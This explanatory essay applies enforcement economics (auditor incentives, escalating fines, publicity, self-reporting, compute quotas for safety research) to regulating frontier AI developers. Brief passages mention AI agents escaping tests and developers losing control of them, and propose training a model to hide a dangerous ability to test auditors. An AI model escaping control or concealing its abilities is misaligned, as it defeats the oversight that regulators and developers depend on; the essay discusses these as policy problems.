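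Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, left about half of 473 plants under the old rules and changed this arrangement for the rest, chosen at random. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within two weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

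The researchers also re-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-check readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

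The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But auditors under the new rules still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

Pollution at the plants with reformed audits fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that lets different pollutants be combined. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because almost all the reduction came from the worst polluters. The worst polluters probably responded most because an honest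 audit substantially raised the expected penalty only for plants far over the limit. According to its records, the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% when a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but every auditor in the reformed group started receiving it at the same time. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They also warned that the effect might fade after the two years they studied, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

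### Twice as many inspections

In another Gujarat experiment run at the same time, the same team doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants, with the extra inspections assigned at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly, even though in Becker's condition doubling the chance of a penalty doubles the expected penalty.

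Inspectors who choose which plants to visit go to some far more often than others. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Using a model of how plants and the regulator behave, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. A random visit usually reached a plant that was not dirty enough for a severe penalty, so random visits raised the number of inspections much more than the expected penalty.

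Random re-checks of auditors worked much better than random inspections of plants, probably because a re-check can expose a false reading at any plant, even a clean one. An AI regulator oversees few enough developers to visit them all, but inside each company it has to decide which of many tests to examine. Random checks are a good way to find out whether a company's records are true, but the regulator needs some idea of where to look if it is to find the most dangerous omission.

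In Gujarat, the regulator chose its targets better than chance but had poor information about pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of real-time air monitors in China, supports this. It found that introducing the monitors led officials to take more action against local firms, improved the choice of targets and reduced pollution.

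### Higher penalties for repeat violators

The US EPA treats a factory more harshly if it has broken air pollution rules before. In 2011 a worker at a large Texas refinery left a valve closed, causing a leak of benzene and other chemicals. EPA then classed the refinery as a "high priority violator". When the refinery had a small release the following year, EPA fined it twice as much as it had for similar earlier releases. The refinery left this status in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control, including better monitoring equipment.

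The working paper Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) describes this system using records of more than 100,000 industrial plants from 2007 to 2013.

| Plant's status | Chance of inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

The averages include the many quarters without a fine. They do not prove that EPA is harsher on repeat offenders for the same conduct, because high priority violators may also commit worse violations. Blundell and colleagues therefore modelled the decisions of the regulator and the plants. Each quarter, the regulator decides whether to inspect a plant, and may then find a violation, impose a fine or change the plant's status. A plant out of compliance decides whether to invest in cleaner equipment, which costs money immediately and improves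 the plant's chance of returning to compliance over the next two quarters.

The economists assumed that each plant chooses whatever costs it least over time, then estimated the costs that would explain how often plants actually invested. In the simplest version of their model, being a high priority violator burdened a plant as much as an extra fine of $10,900 a quarter, perhaps because it harmed the plant's reputation. A typical investment was equivalent to a fine of $480,000.

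The economists used these costs to simulate a system in which all violators faced the same fines, whatever their history. The published version, *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), estimated that pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage at its actual level, regulators would have to collect 519% more in fines.

Escalating fines can achieve a lot while collecting little money, as an invented example shows. Suppose a plant needs a $300,000 upgrade. Fines of $2,000 a quarter would take more than 37 years to reach that amount, so the plant pays them and keeps polluting. At $20,000 a quarter they would take less than four years, so the plant upgrades. The regulator rarely has to collect the higher fines, because most plants act before or soon after they start. It also doesn't need to know what an upgrade costs each plant,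 because plants with cheap repairs make them early and those with expensive ones wait until the fines rise.

Once penalties escalate, making them escalate more steeply has limited value. In the working paper, doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced pollution damage by less than 3%.

These results come from simulations, not an experiment. The simulations assume that plants know how the regulator is likely to treat them, and that changing the fines would not change the average pollution of plants in each status. They varied the fines but kept the regulator's inspection rules fixed, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the extra scrutiny alone.

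New York and Illinois also escalate penalties, tripling the maximum fine after a developer's first violation. Unlike EPA's system, though, neither law brings more inspections afterward. In the earlier example, a violator had a 10% chance of a fine and an honest developer had a 4% chance of a wrongful one. If those chances are the same every year and independent, a violator is 2.5 times as likely as an honest developer to be fined in any one year, and more than six times as likely to be fined in both of two years. Reserving the largest fines for repeat offenders therefore protects honest developers from a regulator's mistakes. However, only 1% of persistent violators would be fined in both years. If more inspections after a first finding raised the chance of detection to 40%, that share would rise to 4%, but the regulator would have to inspect more without making more mistakes.

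### Publicity as a penalty

Unlike FDA's public letters to late companies, a rule at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, happened to create a comparison group. From 2009, OSHA generally issued a press release when a workplace's penalties reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. A workplace with penalties of $39,000 was probably much like one with $41,000, but only the second was likely to appear in the local news.

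Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this cutoff to measure how publicity affected other employers. The American Economic Association's research summary, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), reports that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles. By comparison, an ordinary inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Injuries also fell, so the improvement was not limited to paperwork.

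In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) estimated that the effect extended to employers within 50 kilometres, which improved three-quarters as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. The improvement was larger where local newspapers were strong, and there was none where unions were weak. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions if they have some bargaining power.

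OSHA records violations only at workplaces it inspects, and a press release might change which workplaces it inspects. Johnson discusses this problem in an appendix. The fall in injuries makes it less likely that such a change explains the whole result.

Publicity may add less in the AI industry, where the few developers already follow news about each other closely. But their engineers and researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor, so they may have the bargaining power that made OSHA's press releases effective. A published finding that a company had skipped tests could help its safety staff in arguments with managers. Employers also learned from OSHA's press releases what it punished and how severely. California would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex, so other developers could not learn what the state considered a violation. Regulators have a fair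 reason to stay silent about an unproven accusation, since publicity can punish an innocent company, but that reason no longer applies once they have reached a decision.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

Many American air monitors measure particles on only one day in six, because daily measurements cost about $41,000 a year at each site, compared with $21,000 for the one-in-six schedule. The EPA publishes the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

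The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. The monitoring schedule is the likely cause, because nothing in the weather or the economy follows a six-day cycle. The pattern was absent around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared where a six-day monitor closed. The average gap is small, but people gamed the schedule when the measurements mattered most. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual standard.

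Zou could not identify everyone responsible, but local governments probably played a part. They face penalties if their county exceeds the limits, and on monitored days they were 10% more likely to issue a pollution warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy. Local governments may also switch monitors off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when officials forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

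More frequent monitoring seems to help. At sites that measured pollution every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from chance, although there were signs that people could still game some of these monitors. An AI developer that knows the date of its annual audit could similarly move staff to safety work beforehand and back afterwards. Unannounced checks would make this harder, as would requiring the company to keep records all year.

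### Who should audit AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' safety claims and compare developers' practices with relevant standards. Some of its many contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, so they have both experience of the subject and a stake in it.

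The Gujarat experiment bears most directly on who chooses and pays auditors. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor and forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. But an auditor paid a fixed fee still wants the client to hire it again next year. Under Gujarat's old rules, dishonest auditors could also lose their certificates, but auditors still falsified more than a quarter of the readings. In the British insulation scheme, installers could likewise switch between the bodies that certified them.

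Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also recommend a body to oversee auditors and urgent research into how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies. A state could go further and copy Gujarat's reform by collecting a fixed fee from each developer and assigning it an auditor from an approved list.

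Randomly assigning auditors would be harder with AI developers than with textile factories. Few organisations can examine an advanced model, some of them may already work for the developer, and a new auditor needs months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. A three-year term that the developer could not shorten or renew would preserve most of the auditor's independence without requiring a new auditor to learn the systems every year.

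#### Access to the company

The engineering colleges in Gujarat needed little more than access to a chimney and a drain. An AI auditor may need to interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, how the company trained the model and divided its computing between projects, and the company's records of its safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

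They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to confidential information and less trust in the company's statements. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. AI audits today can therefore catch carelessness more easily than deliberate concealment, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

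AI systems also change quickly, so an accurate audit can soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. They would combine occasional thorough reviews with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for what changes from day to day. This would also mean fewer days when no one is checking on developers.

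#### Smoke and judgement

The biggest obstacle to copying Gujarat's reform is that a regulator can check a smoke reading by measuring again, while the adequacy of a safety test is a judgement. Suppose one auditor thinks three weeks of expert testing were enough to show that a model cannot help make a biological weapon, and another thinks the testing should have lasted eight. No measurement can show which of them is right. If a regulator paid auditors for agreeing with a second opinion, auditors would learn to give the most conventional answer, and both auditors might miss a danger that nobody thought to test for.

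A second auditor can still check the facts behind the judgement. Computing records can show whether a test took place and how long it ran. If the developer has kept a copy of the model, the auditor can repeat the test and compare the scores. These checks make part of a hard-to-measure duty measurable. But as with any measured task, auditors may then spend too much time on the parts that someone will check.

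Regulators could also test auditors' judgement by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. For an AI audit, researchers could train a model to hide a dangerous ability, or remove a required test from a set of records, and then ask auditors to examine the model or the records. If good auditors find 80% of such faults and poor ones 30%, ten faults would usually be enough to tell them apart. The results would give the regulator a better reason to trust one auditor than another, though they would not show whether an auditor could find a danger the researchers had not imagined.

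### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

A developer usually knows about its own failures long before an auditor does. Shavell, who analysed judgment-proof firms, and the legal scholar Louis Kaplow showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) how a regulator can use this knowledge without weakening deterrence. Let a violator who confesses pay slightly less than the expected penalty for staying silent. If it has a chance v of paying a fine F, it will confess for any amount R that satisfies

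R < vF.

If R is only just below vF, breaking the rule costs almost as much as before, so deterrence hardly changes. The regulator no longer has to pay to investigate firms that confess, and a firm that dislikes risk can accept a smaller, guaranteed fine instead of a small chance of a very large one.

In the earlier example of a $900 million fine, a violator expects to pay $90 million, so it will confess only if confessing costs less than that. But full testing costs an honest developer $86 million, including the expected cost of wrongful fines. If confessing cost $80 million, the developer would save money by skipping the tests and confessing. Confessing must therefore cost between $86 million and $90 million, a range that a regulator could hardly calculate in practice.

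The example also shows why modest discounts rarely produce confessions when detection is poor. Halving the fine for firms that report themselves gives a violator with a 10% chance of being caught no reason to confess, because it would be trading an expected fine of $90 million for a certain one of $450 million. A 50% discount works only if the chance of being caught is above 50%.

None of the experiments above tested a discount of this kind, and AI developers would have further reasons to keep quiet. A confession may lead to lawsuits and bad publicity that the regulator does not control. California's suit against OpenAI cites the company's own reports of losing control of its agents. A developer also can't confess to a violation it doesn't know about. It can tell that an agent escaped from a test, but it won't report inadequate testing if it thinks the testing was adequate.

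Discounts may therefore work better for incidents than for the quality of tests. But a developer could avoid having anything to report by not monitoring its agents. To prevent this, a law could reduce the penalty for an escape that the developer reports, but not the penalty for failing to keep the logs that would have revealed it. An auditor could check those logs much as the engineering colleges checked the chimneys, by turning up unannounced and comparing a random sample with what the company had reported.

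## A quota for AI safety research

An auditor who can check a developer's computing logs could also use them to work out what share of its computing goes to safety research. Some researchers want governments to set a minimum for that share, or for safety's share of the research budget. A regulator could check compliance by dividing one number by another, but the result would mean little unless everyone agreed on what counts as safety research.

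### Where the proposal comes from

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known figure in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The article, which *Science* published in May 2024, did not propose a penalty for spending less.

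*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, contains a more detailed plan. It would require developers to use at least 25% of their computing for safety research and 70% to serve outside customers, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise once regulators had learned how to run the scheme.

No frontier AI law in the United States or the EU contains a safety quota. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. None of them requires companies to spend a set share on safety. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think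 tank IFP, proposes that the government use incentives to move resources into safety work or serving customers, but only once automated AI research passes a danger threshold.

Developers rarely publish how much safety research they already do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports one company's estimate for a single week. A quota of 5% of research computing would have required nothing more from Anthropic that week, while a quota of a third would have required more than five times as much computing for safety work. Whether a company meets a quota also depends on whether the quota is a share of its research computing or of all its computing. If research took up 70% of a company's computing, 6% of its research computing would be 4.2% of the total, too little to meet a 5% quota on all computing.

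### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

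Outsiders could not check these reports, because OpenAI had not published how much computing it had secured or how much the team used. The promise was also vague enough to allow very different amounts, including some far below the 20% that a casual reader would have expected. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing when it made the pledge, and then used 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the next four years, or 1,500 in total. If it had to give the team 20 units each year, safety research would get 80 units, about 5% of the total. If it had to give the team 20 units over all four years, safety research would get 1.3%.

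The pledge covered four years, ending in July 2027, and had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have answered in May 2024 that it still had more than three years to provide the computing power. A legal quota would need a published total, a deadline at least once a year and someone with the right to inspect the logs. These are fairly easy to write into a statute, but defining safety research is much harder.

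### Which work is safety research?

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it also helps make a product that companies will be willing to buy. Tests of whether a model can break into computers reveal a danger, and also show how well it would perform as a paid security tool. The research that Bengio and colleagues want to fund includes making models more honest and more reliable in new situations, which customers also want.

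Even a published figure can be hard to interpret. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and evaluation as examples of the safety work in Anthropic's estimate. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* instead describes the category as "safety monitoring". The cost of monitoring grows with the number of AI agents a company uses, so a company could come closer to a quota just by using more agents.

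Publications are also an unreliable measure of how much of a company's research is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates this share by having an AI model classify the titles of each company's research. The estimates are hard to compare because Google DeepMind lists its papers in an index, while OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to put on the front pages of their websites. Titles also don't show how much the research cost.

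#### Evidence from Chinese tax cuts

China has a large tax program that rewards companies for reaching a research quota. A company that qualifies as a high-tech enterprise pays 15% corporate income tax instead of 25%. To qualify, it must spend a minimum share of its sales on research: 3% for large companies, 4% for medium ones and 6% for small ones. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021) studied the program's effects in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*.

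Many companies reported research spending just above the minimum. Reported administrative costs fell sharply at that threshold, which suggests that the companies had relabelled office expenses as research. The economists estimated that relabelling accounted for about a quarter of reported research spending. The rest appears to have been real, so the tax cut produced research, though less than the accounts showed.

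Relabelling would probably be easier under an AI safety quota. A tax inspector can ask why a company has recorded its accountants' salaries as research, but in an AI company the same engineers may run safety and product experiments on the same machines, and each experiment may serve both purposes. However, there are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could examine each much more closely than China could examine thousands of firms.

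### A quota of $1 billion

Take an invented developer that spends $10 billion a year on research and faces a 10% quota, so it owes $1 billion of safety research. It finds $600 million of projects that it would have funded anyway and reports them as safety research. It then pays for $400 million of new work. Its recorded shortfall is

$1 billion − ($600 million + $400 million) = 0.

Raising the penalty rate does not help, because the developer pays nothing whether the law charges $1 or $100 for each missing dollar. It may make things worse by giving the developer more reason to look for projects to relabel.

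The $600 million could be genuine safety research that the developer was already doing, in which case it spends $1 billion on safety research in total. Or it could be ordinary product development under a new name, in which case the developer spends only $400 million. The regulator sees a figure of $1 billion in both cases.

Penalising relabelling directly could work, but only if auditors can recognise it. Suppose they reject 10% of the money a developer has relabelled and mistakenly reject 4% of its honest safety spending. The gap is 6 percentage points, as in the earlier example of safety testing, so the penalty would have to be about $17 for each rejected dollar. If auditors rejected the whole $600 million, the developer would owe $10 billion, which equals its research budget. A regulator would hesitate to impose a penalty that large over a disagreement about what an experiment was for.

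#### A narrower definition

The regulator could refuse to count any work that also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, draw the line this way for a related purpose, limiting the computing that companies spend on capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather class harmless work as capabilities research than miss some capabilities research. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently, even when they disagree about how useful a particular project is.

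This bias suits a limit on capabilities better than a safety quota. Suppose only $100 million of the developer's $600 million passes the narrow test, so it has to find another $900 million. Experienced researchers are scarce, so it moves $300 million of staff and machines out of safety work that no longer counts, such as training its product to refuse dangerous requests. The quota produces $600 million of additional safety research instead of $900 million, and the product may be less safe than before. Employees in Holmström and Milgrom's model similarly neglect the tasks that nobody measures.

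AI Futures Project would avoid most arguments about definitions by making developers publish the code and results of all research that counts. A developer that used this computing to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors would mainly need to check that the developer had published the work, which is much easier than judging the work's purpose. However, a developer would not want to use its best code in research that it had to publish, so the results might not apply to its most advanced models. AI Futures Project therefore allows some exceptions, such as for code that would reveal how a model is built. Some safety research is also dangerous to publish, such as detailed tests of whether a model can help make a weapon.

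A quota still requires someone to measure the computing. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, companies would log every job, including who ran it, on which chips and with what data. AI models and people would classify the jobs. Each company would then publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research, and an auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen do not think this basic method would withstand strong pressure to cheat, but they argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, the error is larger than a 5% quota and more than half of a 10% one. Dean and Larsen also warn that companies may misclassify capabilities work without meaning to deceive.

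#### Paying independent researchers

A buy-out would let the developer pay independent safety researchers instead of doing the work itself. The regulator can check a bank transfer in minutes, and the developer cannot relabel it as product development. But the buy-out is useful only with a narrower definition, because under the broad one the developer has no recorded shortfall to make up.

The price also has to reflect what a developer gains from its own research. If each dollar of in-house safety research brings 25 cents' worth of improvements to its products, the net cost is 75 cents, and the developer will choose a buy-out at any price below that. At 70 cents, a shortfall of $900 million would bring independent researchers $630 million. At $1, the developer would do all the work in-house if it could find the staff.

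Independent researchers might struggle to use so much money well. They often lack the computing to run large experiments, and they cannot study a company's most advanced models without its permission. AI Futures Project proposes letting developers meet the quota by donating computing to outside safety organisations. The developer should not choose who receives its money, or researchers will avoid embarrassing it. A central fund could distribute the money, much as one paid the auditors in the Gujarat experiment.

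#### A waiver that ends

A young company might need time to hire safety researchers. The regulator could let it postpone $300 million of its quota for one year and then require $330 million of work. The extra 10% would discourage needless delay. The waiver should end on a date fixed in advance, after which the company would owe the buy-out payment for any work it still hasn't done. This would prevent the repeated petitions that American refineries file, though a company could still lobby the legislature for more time.

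The table compares these designs for the invented developer.

| Design | What the developer counts towards the quota | New safety work in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Broad definition | $1 billion of its own research | $400 million |
| Narrow definition | $1 billion of its own research | $600 million |
| Narrow definition with a buy-out at 70 cents | $100 million of its own research and $630 million in payments | $630 million, all by independent researchers |
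| Narrow definition with a one-year waiver | $700 million of its own research | $300 million, with $330 million due the next year |

The ranking depends on the invented figures. For example, if auditors could not apply the narrow definition consistently, the developer would avoid the buy-out too, by relabelling other work as safety research.

### What formal models add

Economists have built several mathematical models of investment in AI safety. The models are useful for testing whether a rule would work if everyone obeyed it, but they mostly leave out the possibility that companies would relabel other work as safety research.

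#### Should the share stay the same?

Gan models a developer that divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers during a period of very fast AI progress. In the baseline, safety research gets 5% of the computing and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from an AI Futures Project scenario. Raising the safety share to about 15% by taking computing from customers cuts the chance to 58%. Starting the safety share above a third and then lowering it takes the same total amount from customers but cuts the chance to 51%, because early discoveries make all later models safer. If the baseline chance is 25% instead, the falling share reduces it to 14%.

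These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The comparison between early and late research is more useful, but it is in tension with AI Futures Project's plan to start at 5% and rise to 25%. The two are compatible if the low starting share is a trial that ends before Gan's period, which begins when AI can fully automate coding.

Gan also examined what happens when a regulator has to choose a fixed share before knowing how well safety research works. This adds at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk in the main case, as long as safety research does not also make models more capable. If it does, the added risk can reach almost 6 points. Capabilities then advance faster than the regulator expected, so the regulator could have demanded more safety research without exceeding the limits on delay and on losses to customers. Uncertainty about which work improves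 capabilities is therefore a problem even when nobody cheats.

A fixed share can also fall behind as models improve. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers split their computing between safety (S) and performance (P). For each developer,

odds of avoiding a disaster = k × S^α ÷ P^(θβ),

where k is a constant, α and β show how strongly safety and performance respond to computing, and θ shows how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. If a developer multiplies all its computing by the same amount, the odds improve only if α is greater than θβ.

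Suppose α and β are both 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples, and θ is 1.5. A developer under a 10% quota uses 1 unit of computing for safety and 9 for performance, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are 9 to 1, or 90%. If it quadruples both amounts, it still meets the quota, but its odds fall to about 6.4 to 1, or 86%. To stay at 90%, it would need 8 units for safety alongside 36 for performance, a share of 18%. If θ were below 1, models under the fixed quota would become safer as computing grew. Nobody knows the true value of θ, so a legislature that chose a fixed percentage would be guessing.

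#### Who should carry the duty?

Many companies build products on models that other companies have trained. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety standard that applies only to the product companies can reduce safety, because the model's developer leaves the safety work to them.

A simplified version of their model shows how. Suppose each point of safety adds $200,000 to a product's revenue, which the developer and the product company share equally. Adding x points of safety costs either of them $10,000 × x². Without regulation, each adds 5 points, because a sixth would cost $110,000 and bring in only $100,000. The product reaches 10 points, and the developer receives $1 million in revenue, less $250,000 in safety costs, for a profit of $750,000.

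Now the regulator requires the product company to reach 8 points. The developer can stop investing, because the product company will have to meet the requirement alone. The developer then makes $800,000, which is more than before. The product company spends $640,000 and still makes $160,000, so it stays in business. The product ends up with 8 points of safety instead of 10. If the regulator also requires 5 points from the developer, the product returns to 10. In the full model, the companies also bargain over how to share the revenue.

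Other assumptions remove this effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing product companies that buy access to one developer's model. In this version, minimum safety levels never reduce total investment, though very strict ones lower profits and could drive companies away. Without regulation, the developer may invest too little, because its customers do not pay it for the full benefit of a safer model. This possible underinvestment is a reason to put a duty on the developer, as a frontier quota would.

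Tsoy assumes that audits and sufficiently large fines enforce the rules perfectly, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The model also measures safety investment by the amount of useful safety training data, so a company cannot comply by relabeling a project as safety work. The results therefore support a perfectly enforced minimum level of safety more than they support a minimum level of spending. They also show that a minimum has no effect if companies already exceed it, as with a 5% quota for a developer already at 6%.

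### Spending or results?

The case for a quota is strongest for research that benefits everyone. A method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models might help every developer, but the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. AI Futures Project points out that rules based on a company's current risk may not encourage research that takes years to produce results. A quota supports such research even if nobody yet knows how to test whether a model is safe. It also gives officials less discretion, which makes it harder for a government to use the rule against a company it dislikes.

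But spending is a poor guide to safety, and in PG&E's case accountants could not agree whether the company had underspent. A developer could spend $1 billion on safety research and learn nothing useful, or find a cheap method that makes its models much safer and still have to spend the rest of the money. A quota also does not slow the development of dangerous models. If the developer in the example doubles its research budget to $20 billion, it must spend another $1 billion on safety research but has another $9 billion for everything else. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow the growth of capabilities as well as invest in preventing risks. AI Futures Project's minimum of 70% for customers would slow that growth by limiting the computing left for capability research.

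The alternative is to let a developer release a model only after showing it is safe enough, much as the FDA can require a trial before approval. Besides the spending, Bengio and colleagues want developers to make a safety case, a structured argument that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, with claims that evidence could disprove. Relabelling other work as safety research would gain a developer nothing under this rule, because the regulator would not ask what the research had cost. The developer would also have the same reason to hurry as a drug company waiting for approval.

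AI Futures Project prefers a limit on risk in principle. In one example, independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a permanent loss of human control, and the government would require that chance to stay below 1% a month. This would reward a developer for using a safer design or withdrawing a misbehaving model, neither of which counts towards a quota. But no company could prove its risk level as it can prove a payment. The assessors would have to predict events that have never happened, while companies pressed them for lower estimates.

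A regulator could combine both approaches by requiring evidence about each dangerous model and a modest payment from every developer into a fund for independent research. If the payment were 2% of the research budget, the developer in the example would owe $200 million and could not reduce it by relabelling its own projects as safety research. It might try to move spending out of its research budget, but the regulator could base the payment on total computing costs instead.

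Developers could start publishing their computing shares before any of this became law. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such figures, verified by outside evaluators. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry heavier liability. Under SB 53, a developer that published a false figure would risk a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with $10 billion to spend on research.
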